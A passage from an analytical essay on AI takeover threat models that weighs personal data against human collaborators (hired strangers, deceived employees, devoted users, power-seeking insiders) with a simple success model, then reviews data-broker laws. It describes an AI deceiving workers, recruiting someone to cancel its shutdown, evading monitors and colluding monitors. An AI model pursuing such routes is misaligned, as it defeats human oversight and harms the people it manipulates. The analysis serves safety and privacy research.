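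Others think the robots would not need to be secret, because companies would buy machines that worked more cheaply than people, and the AI could wait until those machines ran most of the economy. A more extreme suggestion is that one remote-controlled robot could build a second from salvaged parts, and the two could then build more. Sceptics reply that each generation would be less reliable than the last, and that salvaged chips would eventually run out.

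An AI might also keep people working. Most employees do what they are told, and a police officer will arrest someone because a computer lists a warrant. An AI that controlled wages and orders could benefit from that habit without winning anyone's loyalty. Millions of workers could refuse together, though Forethought points out that strikes could become ineffective once AI can replace the strikers. An AI would probably depend on people most between its first open move and the time when robots could maintain its hardware.

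### Hired strangers

The easiest collaborator to find is a stranger who wants money. If an AI pays someone to rent a warehouse in his own name, he is a collaborator even if he thinks his customer is human.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that the site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. By July the site claimed 776,000. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed jobs.

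Many of the profiles may be worthless. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, based on data a researcher had downloaded from the site. Of 500,000 profiles in February, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells AI tools, and the zeros could mean the site failed to record bookings.

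The site offered much less work than its early publicity suggested. In February Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. That number probably counts vacancies, because on 20 February Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 public listings, which together sought 12,049 workers. A single listing could ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. Workers had filled between about 1 and 2.5 per cent of the places, depending on which of the study's figures is right. Of 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. People could do more than nine in ten of the jobs remotely, so few of the jobs would have given an AI someone to act for it in the physical world.

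About a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, though humans can use those channels too. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but does not show that an AI chose the jobs for its own purposes.

Reporters who looked for satisfied workers found few. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that a WIRED reporter spent on the site. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Every task he tried was advertising for AI start-ups. Semafor mentions a more practical case, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

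Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a ...*, describes an agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea for $270. The man complained that he had not received his money, but the agent's human handlers said they had sent it. The agent could not view the man's photographs or videos, so the handlers told it what they showed and that the moment of release was missing. An AI acting alone would have had to take the man's word that he had released the lobster, or find another way to check.

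Agents have had more success as managers of real businesses. Andon Labs, an AI start-up, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an agent called Luna decide what to do with it, according to the trade news site blooloop. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Another of the company's agents went through the same steps to find a barista for a café in Stockholm. These agents could recruit people for ordinary paid work, and the workers knew their manager was an AI.

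But in both places people supplied what the agents lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. The company also signed the lease in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, Pandey explains in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026), although headlines said an AI had fired the worker.

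A hired stranger can carry things, sign papers and go to a particular address, but he has no access to the systems an AI would need to control. Strangers are also cheap to hire, since the median job on RentAHuman offered $25 per worker. At that rate, $5,000 would pay for 200 jobs.

### Deceived employees

An AI may be able to use an employee's access without asking him to betray anyone. A technician will probably move a server if he receives a routine work order to do so. If a colleague asks why, he can show the order and explain it sincerely, which makes him more convincing than an accomplice who has to lie.

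The deception limits what the AI can ask for. The technician will move a server, but he may phone his manager if the order tells him to disconnect the alarm first. Each request has to look normal for his job, so the AI would need to know how the organisation works. It would also have to keep its story consistent in case two deceived employees compared notes. People can also recognise the deception, as the target of the fake online identities in the July 2026 cybersecurity test did.

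The truth about a task is easier to hide from strangers because they don't know what normal work for the customer looks like. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including all those that came through software channels. The workers saw a description of their own task but had no reliable way to learn who wanted it done or why.

### Devoted followers

Some people might help an AI because they care about it. Chatbots have already inspired strong loyalty, even though none is known to have tried to recruit anyone.

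In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Some users regarded the older model as a friend or partner, and they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests. These users had delayed a model's retirement by about six months, which is the sort of thing a misaligned AI might want. But they acted openly, as customers whose complaints could cost the company money, and didn't have to break rules or keep secrets.

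People with inside access can also become devoted to an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said it had asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to his home to talk to it. His loyalty led Google to put him on leave and later dismiss him, so he soon lost the access that would have made him useful to an AI.

The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows how far someone might go with a chatbot's encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, which he had entered with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he considered his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him. However, Chail was psychotic at the time and had formed the plan himself, and reinforcing an existing intention is easier than giving someone a new one.

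These three cases are weak evidence of how common such devotion is, and none involved an AI with a plan. But they suggest that an AI would find willing helpers more easily than discreet ones. Many of GPT-4o's admirers campaigned in public, and Lemoine went to the press. A popular chatbot would hardly need a data broker to find followers, since lonely or admiring users tell it about themselves. It would have more trouble finding a follower who was stable, discreet and employed where they could help.

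### Powerful insiders

A chief executive or general could give an AI authority, access and cover all at once. Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power for themselves, and it considers the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. Such a leader might staff an institution with AI systems that obey only him, build a secret loyalty to himself into systems others will use, or keep the most capable AI to himself. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters stopped other forces from intervening, so he would not need to control a whole army.

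A leader who attempted a coup with the help of a misaligned AI would be its collaborator without realising it. Forethought expects that such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from him. The AI would have to deceive him only about whose side it was on, because he would have good reasons of his own to take steps that helped it. He might order engineers to train systems that can hide their loyalties from inspectors, rush those systems into the armed forces, or follow the AI's advice without understanding it.

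An AI could also approach potential collaborators first. According to one argument, it would divide and rule, offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence through each of them, as Spanish conquistadors did in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, but tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies, who had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone, later fought beside him. An AI that made similar offers to a politician, a general and a company director would not need any of them to favour rule by machines.

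Such an offer is weak because the AI cannot guarantee it. Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI to replace even his closest allies once he no longer needed them. An AI could do the same to the leader, and no court would enforce their bargain. A cautious insider would therefore refuse, but ambitious people have often joined stronger partners they believed they could control.

Insiders may become more useful to an AI as their organisations automate, because fewer employees would be left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought warns that even weapons research might no longer need humans, who could otherwise blow the whistle.

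### What collaborators cost

Every collaborator can report the AI. As with blackmail, the risk begins when the AI first approaches someone and grows with each further attempt. Unlike a blackmail victim, a willing helper has no secret to protect by staying quiet. He may change his mind, boast to a friend or ask for more money. If he goes to the police, he can bring messages and payment records.

Helpers also keep their other loyalties. In 1605 a group of English Catholics planned to blow up the House of Lords with the king inside. Their leader later brought in more men to provide money and horses. Shortly before the planned explosion, Lord Monteagle received an anonymous letter warning him to stay away from Parliament, and he took it to the government. Many historians suspect that Francis Tresham, the last recruit and Monteagle's brother-in-law, sent it. An AI might check a recruit's messages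 and debts and still not foresee whom he would want to save.

Research on conspiracies is little help in estimating how often this would happen. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes put the chance of exposure as low as about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, ten people plotting a serious crime would be exposed about once in 25,000 years, which is hard to believe. He based the estimate on three scandals that had all come to light, and he counted large workforces in which many people may have known nothing worth revealing.

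Coups provide a better record of what happens when plotters act. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. Even with soldiers on their side, the plotters held power for at least a week in only about half of them. The true failure rate for such plots must be higher, because the count leaves out those that somebody betrayed before they began.

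An AI has an advantage over human plotters because its helpers never need to meet. It could give each of them a small task with an innocent explanation, so anyone who went to the police could describe only an odd job for an unknown customer. This works best for tasks like making deliveries or renting rooms. It works less well for cancelling a shutdown, because the executive who cancels it knows what he has done and his staff will want to know why.

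## Which adds more to an AI's chances, data or collaborators?

A collaborator can cancel a shutdown for an AI or report the AI for asking, while data can do neither. A simple model makes it easier to compare how much each adds to an AI's chances of carrying out a plan. All the numbers in the model are invented, so it shows how data and collaborators interact but doesn't estimate how likely a takeover is.

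### A model with two factors

Suppose a plan works only if the AI picks the right target and can then act on it. The target might be the one engineer who can delay a shutdown. Let *T* be the chance that the AI picks the right target, and *A* the chance that it acts successfully once it has. Then

success = *T* × *A*

Data mostly raise *T*, and collaborators mostly raise *A*. An AI with little authority might start with *T* at 0.5 and *A* at 0.1. Good data raise *T* to 0.9, and a collaborator raises *A* to 0.5. The last column of the table shows an AI that people already trust with authority, so *A* starts at 0.9. Its collaborator is assumed to be perfect and raises *A* to 1, which favors collaborators in the comparison.

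| What the AI gains | AI with little authority | AI already trusted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% |
| Data | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| A collaborator | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.5 × 1 = 50% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% | 0.9 × 1 = 90% |

For the AI with little authority, data add 4 percentage points to its chances and a collaborator adds 20. Together they add 40, which is 16 more than the sum of the separate gains, because the AI can use the data to identify which engineer matters and send the collaborator to her office.

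For the trusted AI the order is reversed, with data adding 36 points and even a perfect collaborator only 5. Data add more than before because their value is the rise in *T* multiplied by *A*, and *A* is now nine times as large, though the data themselves are no better.

Improving the scarcer input therefore usually helps more. An AI that picks the right target half the time can at most double its chances by choosing better, while one that can act only one time in ten could in principle multiply its chances by ten. But the AI also has to be able to improve the scarcer input enough. A weak collaborator who raised *A* from 0.1 to 0.15 would bring success to 7.5 per cent, less than the 9 per cent that data would give.

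*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same arithmetic to firms. The O-ring was the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one part among thousands. If every task has to go right, a careful worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are careful too. Kremer also assumes that a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. An AI would face a similar limit, because ten strangers hired for odd jobs could not replace one executive who can postpone a shutdown.

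When tasks come one after another, his model puts the most reliable workers last, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. An AI would contact a person late in its plan, and a mistake there can also expose it, so data that let it discard a bad target beforehand are useful.

The model may exaggerate how strictly each input limits the other. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses a more flexible formula in which the strength of bottlenecks can vary. In one example, machines account for a third of research spending, and bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study estimated for the typical field. Even infinitely productive machines would then make research only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. Jones is writing about laboratories, where nobody is trying to stop the work, but the example shows that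 a shortage of one input can sharply limit the gains from another without eliminating them.

### When data and collaborators replace each other

Two inputs are *complements* if having one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* if it makes the other less valuable. Multiplying *T* by *A* assumes that data and collaborators are complements, so it is worth checking whether they would be in practice.

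The table leaves out the difficulty and risk of recruiting a collaborator. Suppose the AI has to approach someone, that the person has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, and that half of those who refuse report the approach, which ends the plan. Without data, the AI with little authority would then have a 4.75 per cent chance of success, slightly worse than the 5 per cent it has if it contacts nobody. Now suppose that data raise *T* to 0.9 and also triple the chance of finding someone who agrees, to 30 per cent. Its chance of success rises to about 17 per cent. The data now add 12 points, three times as much as in the table, because they make approaching someone a better option than acting alone.

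The answer depends on whether personal data can predict who would help the AI, which nobody has tested. If it can't, and only one in ten of the people the AI approaches agrees to help, the AI has a better chance if it keeps its data and approaches nobody.

Data could also help an AI keep a collaborator, for instance by showing that he has started meeting with a lawyer, but the records would have to be current.

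But an insider often knows what the AI would have looked up. An engineer who joins the AI can tell it who approves shutdowns and which colleague is on holiday. Suppose she raises *A* to 0.5 as before and also raises *T* to 0.85. Success is then 42.5 per cent, and buying data adds only 2.5 points, compared with 4 without her, so in this case the data and the insider are substitutes. Data and helpers can also be different ways to get the same thing. If a helper opens a bank account in his own name, for example, the AI has little use for stolen identities.

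Data and collaborators usually complement each other while an AI is looking for help, but they may become substitutes once it has a well-informed insider. A hired stranger lacks an insider's knowledge, so an AI that relied on strangers would still need data.

### The four situations

An AI that has escaped with few resources is closest to the first column of the table. A collaborator would add more than data would, perhaps by a wider margin than in the table. Agents can already identify many people from public sources for a few dollars each, so *T* may start well above 0.5 when the target is a prominent person. If *T* started at 0.8, buying data would add one point.

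An AI working inside an organisation may already have the authority in the second column, and the organisation often supplies the data too, so records from a data broker might add little. They would be more useful against someone outside the organisation, such as an official drafting a restriction.

For a vastly superhuman AI, both chances might be close to 1. If each were 0.95, the plan would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and raising either to 1 would add less than 5 percentage points.

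An AI that already has power can act, but it may not know who is working against it, because its opponents have good reason to hide. *T* may therefore be its weak point, and of the four it would gain the most from data. But it would want fresh records, and it could order people to collect them.

### Whether the AI would try at all

So far the model has assumed that the AI attempts its plan. In Joe Carlsmith's framework, whether it does depends partly on its chance of success. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but success would mean lying, stealing and living abroad under a false name. She weighs that life and the risk of getting caught against keeping a job she may quite like.

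A rough version of the framework fits in one line. Let *G* be how much better success would be, in the AI's own terms, than carrying on as normal, after allowing for any steps it dislikes. Let *L* be how much worse failure would be. The AI gains by trying if its chance of success is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If success would be four times as good as failure would be bad, this threshold is 20 per cent. The AI with little authority would then not attempt a takeover with data alone, when its chance of success is 9 per cent, but would with a collaborator, when its chance is 25 per cent. The collaborator therefore raises the chance of a successful takeover from zero to 25 per cent, because the AI would not try without him. For the trusted AI, suppose failure would be one and a half times as bad as success would be good, so the threshold is 60 per cent. Data would then change its decision,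 but a perfect collaborator would not.

So an input that carries an AI past its threshold can matter far more than its effect on the chance of success suggests, while one that leaves it short may not matter at all. Nobody knows where a real system's threshold would lie, or whether its behaviour would follow such a calculation. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes an AI with an extremely high threshold. The AI wants only to make a single paperclip, and might take over the world to check that the paperclip exists, but only if the attempt had no downside. Even a 1 per cent risk of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make the attempt less appealing.

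An AI would decide whether to act based on its own estimate of its chances, which could be wrong. If it trusted an inaccurate file from a data broker, it might believe it had found the right engineer, act too early and reveal itself. Bad data could therefore increase the number of attempts while reducing the number that succeed.

Unlike data, collaborators can also reduce the AI's gains by requiring a share of the power. The earlier essay points out that an AI that needs other AIs with different values to help it take over should expect less power for its own values afterwards. The same applies if it needs help from a general who wants a ministry in return.

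A commenter on the earlier essay argued that an AI would often do better without a violent or unlawful takeover. It could seek the right to sell its own labour, grow rich and buy what it wanted, without fighting people and other AIs that had their own reasons to resist. Another commenter replied that a takeover need not be violent or unlawful. AIs might spread an ideology that led people to serve them, or persuade politicians to permit something ruinous. The first commenter's objection is strongest against plots that rely on blackmail and secret recruits, which have a high risk of failure and severe consequences if they fail, and weaker against an AI that gains its position openly.

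### Would a superhuman AI need anybody's files?

Some argue that a clever enough AI could work out anything it would learn from a purchased file, so laws on data brokers would be irrelevant to the systems that people should fear most. Models have already begun to make such inferences in a small way by recognising some anonymous writers from memory.

Intelligence can't always replace observation, however. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the need for data among the limits on what even a very capable AI can do. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but lack the measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone built a bigger accelerator. Similarly, an AI can't work out by reasoning which of two colleagues has the spare key if nothing it has seen depends on the answer.

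People may also be hard to predict even from good data. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If errors double every day, data a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in this way, which would make people harder to manipulate. They accept that the question of how much chaos in the brain affects behaviour is partly unsolved.

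A reply titled *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this reasoning would also rule out human planning, which works. An AI needs only to find more of the world's regularities than people have found. It can also control systems it cannot predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright. An AI that couldn't foresee whether an engineer would be at her desk on Thursday might invite her to a meeting elsewhere.

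That last move requires an ability to act, which a better forecast would not provide. The objection is therefore fairly strong against *purchased* data, since a very capable AI could steal or collect its own data, or do without it. The objection is weaker against information in general, and it gives no reason to think that such an AI could carry out its plans without people or machines. Amodei expects intelligence to run into such limits at first and find ways around them over time. Purchased files would matter most in that early period, when an AI can use them but can't yet easily get the same information another way.

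### Data that help the defenders

People trying to catch a rogue AI also use data, so abundant records could make its position worse. We can account for this by adding a third factor to the model, the chance that the AI stays unnoticed. Suppose the same records raise *T* from 0.5 to 0.9 but halve the chance of staying unnoticed. The first effect multiplies the AI's chance of success by 1.8 and the second by 0.5, so that chance falls to nine-tenths of its original value.

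Developers can learn a good deal from records of how people use their systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ways in which Claude might undermine its users' judgement. The study used a privacy-preserving tool that rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, and it found patterns that occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Those users had no reason to hide anything from the tool, whereas a rogue AI would try to look ordinary, so the study shows only that rare patterns can be found.

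Because rogue sessions would be rare, finding them would also take a lot of work. If 10 sessions in a million were rogue, and a monitor caught nine of them while wrongly flagging one ordinary session in a thousand, investigators would face about 1,000 false alarms for 9 real ones. They might use other AIs to check the alarms. Carlsmith thinks that systems whose goals extend only to the short task in front of them could do this work, for instance by judging whether an action looks suspicious. Monitors with more ambitious goals might collude with the AI they were supposed to watch.

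Attackers and defenders mostly need different data. An attacker needs information about people, while a defender needs server logs, payment records and the models' own records of their actions, which show what AI systems have been doing. For example, a developer can notice that its model has copied a file without having the public's phone locations. The objection is stronger for banks and cloud companies, which may need some personal data to tell a real customer from an invented one.

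Collaborators can defeat this kind of monitoring in a way that data cannot. An engineer who covers for the AI makes it more likely to stay unnoticed and better able to act, at least until she changes her mind.

### Power without a plot

AIs might also end up in control without any of them planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they needed people to run them. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to rivals that didn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same route as accumulated delegation, in which each decision to hand something over is reasonable, but the decisions together weaken the institutions through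 which people could object.

On this account, whether an AI could buy personal data or recruit an engineer matters little, because institutions would hand over the records and the authority themselves. The people who did so would think they were improving efficiency.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide into this so smoothly. He argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the movements, political conflicts and changes of mind that major technologies have tended to provoke, any of which could slow or reverse the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* does anticipate that people might notice and organise, but argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. Jedlička's argument makes an uninterrupted slide seem less likely,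 but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed.

The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied offer a little evidence about individuals. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or judgement. Such conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear, and the trend comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback. These findings about individuals are also weak evidence that a government could become unable to overrule a chatbot.

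Slow delegation can make a later takeover easier by moving AIs from the first column of the table to the second, though it is not itself a takeover as defined here, since no AI has to work against human oversight. Each time an organisation gives its systems more authority, *A* rises, and so does the value of any data that improve *T*. The same records that added 4 points for an AI with little authority would add 36 for a trusted successor that turned out to be misaligned.

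### What researchers could measure

Experiments could replace some of the invented numbers. Jones notes that researchers can estimate how strongly inputs limit one another by varying them and observing how the output changes. Here, they could create a fictional town whose residents have jobs, families and secrets, and ask AI agents to get a certain decision changed. Some agents would receive files on the residents like those sold by data brokers, some a simulated collaborator, some both and some neither. The files should contain errors at the rates found in audits of real brokers, because error-free data would make the agents look too capable.

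If the true success rates were those in the table's first column, researchers could measure the 16-point bonus from combining the two inputs to within about 5 points with 800 runs in each of the four groups. With 200 runs in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and they would often miss the difference between 5 and 9 per cent.

Such trials would measure *T* better than *A*. It would be clear whether an agent had found the right official in the synthetic town, but whether she gives in depends on how realistic she is. Researchers using simulated people have already misjudged how well a personalised chatbot would persuade real ones. Volunteers in a staged workplace would give a better estimate of *A*, provided they had agreed beforehand to some deception.

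Success rates also wouldn't measure how often agents decide to try. To study that, researchers could give agents an ordinary task with a forbidden shortcut and record how often they take it with and without files on the people involved. If agents took the shortcut more often with the files, the data would add to the danger even in runs where the attempt failed.

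## Would collecting and selling less data lower the risk of takeover?

Nobody has run those experiments yet. Lawmakers have been restricting personal data for years to protect people from companies, criminals and foreign spies, but none of their laws mentions misaligned AI. Some would still hinder such an AI because they limit what a seller may sell to anyone. Others depend on the buyer's identity, which an AI could fake.

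### Data minimization as a legal rule

*Data minimization* is the rule that an organisation collects, keeps and shares only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for purposes the organisation has stated in advance. For example, a weather app may read a phone's location to fetch a local forecast, but it doesn't need to keep a year of positions or sell them to do that.

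How much a privacy law limits data collection depends largely on who chooses the purpose. Under the GDPR the company does, so one that wants to target advertisements can argue that it needs a detailed profile, although it also needs a legal basis such as consent. Maryland has a stricter rule for precise location and other sensitive data. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that a company there may collect or share such data only if this is "strictly necessary" for a product or service the customer requested. If a customer asks only for a weather forecast, the company can't justify collecting more of this data by adding advertising as a purpose.

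A strict privacy law doesn't guarantee that brokers will stop selling sensitive data. The GDPR had been in force for more than six years when European journalists obtained broker files that showed hundreds of phones inside EU institutions. Brokers might have offered even more data without the law, but an AI could still have found a seller easily.

### Bans on selling precise location

Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia have banned the sale of precise location data. Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Joins Oregon, Maryland With Geolocation Data Sale Ban* (2026) reported that Virginia's would start in July. Massachusetts may also ban such sales. The state's House voted 146 to 0 for a bill that includes a blanket ban, and in June legislators appointed a committee to reconcile it with the Senate's version, according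 to Advocate News.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, which would have stopped companies from selling sensitive personal data (Consumer Reports, *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*). He called this "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

The five states have only about a tenth of the US population, but they include Maryland and Virginia, where many military and intelligence staff live. Northern Virginia also has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, which is not one of the five, so many of the engineers an AI might track have no such protection.

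Where selling location data is banned, an AI loses the easiest way to get a history of someone's movements, because a law-abiding broker would refuse the sale whatever name the AI gave. EFF adds that a ban removes a strong incentive to collect and store the data, which would also leave less for thieves to steal.

The bans do not cover everything a broker could pass on. Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026) points out that Virginia's law defines a sale as an exchange for money, which may leave brokers free to swap data for other data. The law also leaves out imprecise location. Maryland counts a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,750 feet, or about 530 metres. A circle of that radius covers 0.9 square kilometres, which can hold thousands of people in a city.

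A single point that vague would not reveal anyone's home, but a series of them could still identify a phone. In the 2013 study, four points singled out 95 per cent of people even though the positions were only as precise as the nearest phone antenna. An AI with such data might see that one phone spends its weekdays near a certain data centre, but it would need another source to learn where the owner lives.

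Enforcement is another weakness. None of the five laws expressly lets people sue a company that sells their location, so state officials have to find and pursue violations.

Some companies may already be breaking Maryland's law. On 19 August 2026 a Georgetown University law clinic filed a complaint on behalf of 12 organisations, asking the state's attorney general to investigate. The complaint accuses seven companies, according to CBS News' *Coalition alleges companies are violating Maryland's new data privacy law*. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, reports that the companies are accused of selling location data, selling personal information to federal immigration authorities, or both. One of them, Penlink, sells phone locations. Others sell car locations from cameras that read number plates. This tracking is harder to avoid than phone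 tracking because a driver can't leave the plate at home.

Penlink and Thomson Reuters deny the allegations, and the attorney general's office declined to comment. If the complaint is right, the strictest rule in the United States has not stopped the trade. But Penlink told Joffe-Block that it does not process or sell Maryland residents' precise locations. If that is true, at least one large seller leaves those locations out of its product, as the law was meant to ensure.

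### California's deletion system

With a single request, Californians can ask every registered data broker to delete their records. The state's 2023 Delete Act created this system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. For 70 per cent of them, at least 100 brokers had deleted data.

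These users are only about 1.4 per cent of California's population. An AI that could use any of several thousand people would still find plenty who had not signed up. The system is more useful to someone who knows she might be a target and enrols.

Even she could not get all her data deleted. Brokers can keep information from public records, so a people-search site could still list her home address if it appears in a property register. DROP covers just over 650 brokers, while He et al. counted 2,024 across the United States, though some of those may hold nothing on Californians. A broker that identifies her phone only by its advertising ID may also fail to find her record unless she looks up that ID and adds it to her request.

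An AI needs only one surviving copy. Suppose 30 brokers hold an engineer's address, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to delete it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If each broker failed to delete her data only 1 per cent of the time, an AI that checked every broker would still have a 26 per cent chance of finding it. Deletion therefore has to be nearly perfect to hide her from such an AI. It protects her better from a stalker who gives up after trying two websites.

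Many brokers registered in California don't comply with its privacy law. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined all 522 brokers registered there in 2025. The law requires brokers to publish how many privacy requests they receive, but only 9 per cent published everything required, and about 45 per cent published nothing. The researchers also tried to follow the request process at 250 of the brokers and weighted the results to represent all 522. They estimated that 43 per cent of brokers made it impossible to exercise every right the law grants, and that 64 per cent put needless obstacles in the way, such as the eight consecutive puzzles one broker made people solve to prove they were human.

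The 9 per cent figure does not measure how many brokers delete records, since a broker that neglects its statistics may still do so. About 88 per cent of brokers offered some way to request deletion, and those that published figures said they had granted more than 80 per cent of such requests. But in an earlier study, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers’ CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) asked 543 registered brokers what data they held, and more than 40 per cent never answered.

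Both studies predate DROP, which should remove many of these obstacles by replacing hundreds of forms with one. But it only reaches brokers that register. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California’s Strict Privacy Laws* (2026) lists self-registration, inconsistent penalties and an under-resourced enforcement agency among the likely reasons for non-compliance. Independent audits of brokers do not begin until 2028.

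Fines for failing to register have been small. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a Virginia-based company that agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late. Ignoring deletion requests could cost much more, because the Delete Act sets a fine of $200 per request per day. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

Newsom signed another law in September that extends deletion rights beyond data brokers. At present, an ordinary business in California must delete the data a customer gave it, but may keep data it bought about her from someone else. That exception ends on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The change would matter most for an AI that works inside such a business and can open its customer files.

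Deleting a broker's record does not remove the data from an AI model that has already learned from it. Since 2026 brokers in California have had to disclose whether they sell to developers of generative AI, and 32 said they do, according to Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026). They do not have to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether the sales include home addresses or consist mostly of harmless business listings, or whether any of the data has been used to train a model.

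### Limits on sales to foreign adversaries

Two federal measures restrict who may buy Americans' data. A 2024 Act bars data brokers from giving sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, also covers Cuba and Venezuela and applies to more kinds of seller. It mostly concerns bulk data, such as precise locations for more than 1,000 devices or health records for more than 10,000 people. The rule has no minimum size for data marketed as being about government staff or for locations at certain government sites.

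The rule also covers some indirect sales. An American company that sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to the listed countries. An intelligence service that used an obvious front company might therefore fail to get the data.

Neither measure would stop an AI from buying data in the name of an invented US company, because both target foreign adversaries. They might incidentally hinder it if it ran on a server in one of the listed countries, or if brokers became more careful about all their customers. The volume thresholds would also matter less to an AI than to a spy agency building a national database, since files on twenty people could be enough for the AI.

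### Government purchases and phone carriers

An AI that works for a government agency could read data the agency has bought, so limiting these purchases would reduce what it could learn. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that the police carry out a search under the Constitution when they demand that a technology company identify the phones in a given area. But agencies can still buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. Joffe-Block reports that lawmakers from both parties want to close this gap and that Congress has not yet done so.

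Maryland bars brokers from selling residents' locations to the police without a legal process such as a warrant or subpoena. If Congress passed a similar rule for federal agencies, an AI inside an agency would have less new data to search, but it could still read whatever the agency had already bought or collected.

Phone carriers hold location data even on people who let no app use their location, because a carrier has to know roughly where a phone is to connect its calls. The large American carriers used to sell access to this data through intermediaries. According to Techdirt's *Location data stories*, the buyers included stalkers and people pretending to be police officers.

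News reports exposed the trade in 2018, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered penalties totaling about $196 million against four carriers. The carriers argued that the agency had denied them a jury trial. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against them. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the penalties survived because they are not binding. A carrier can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then win a jury trial to collect.

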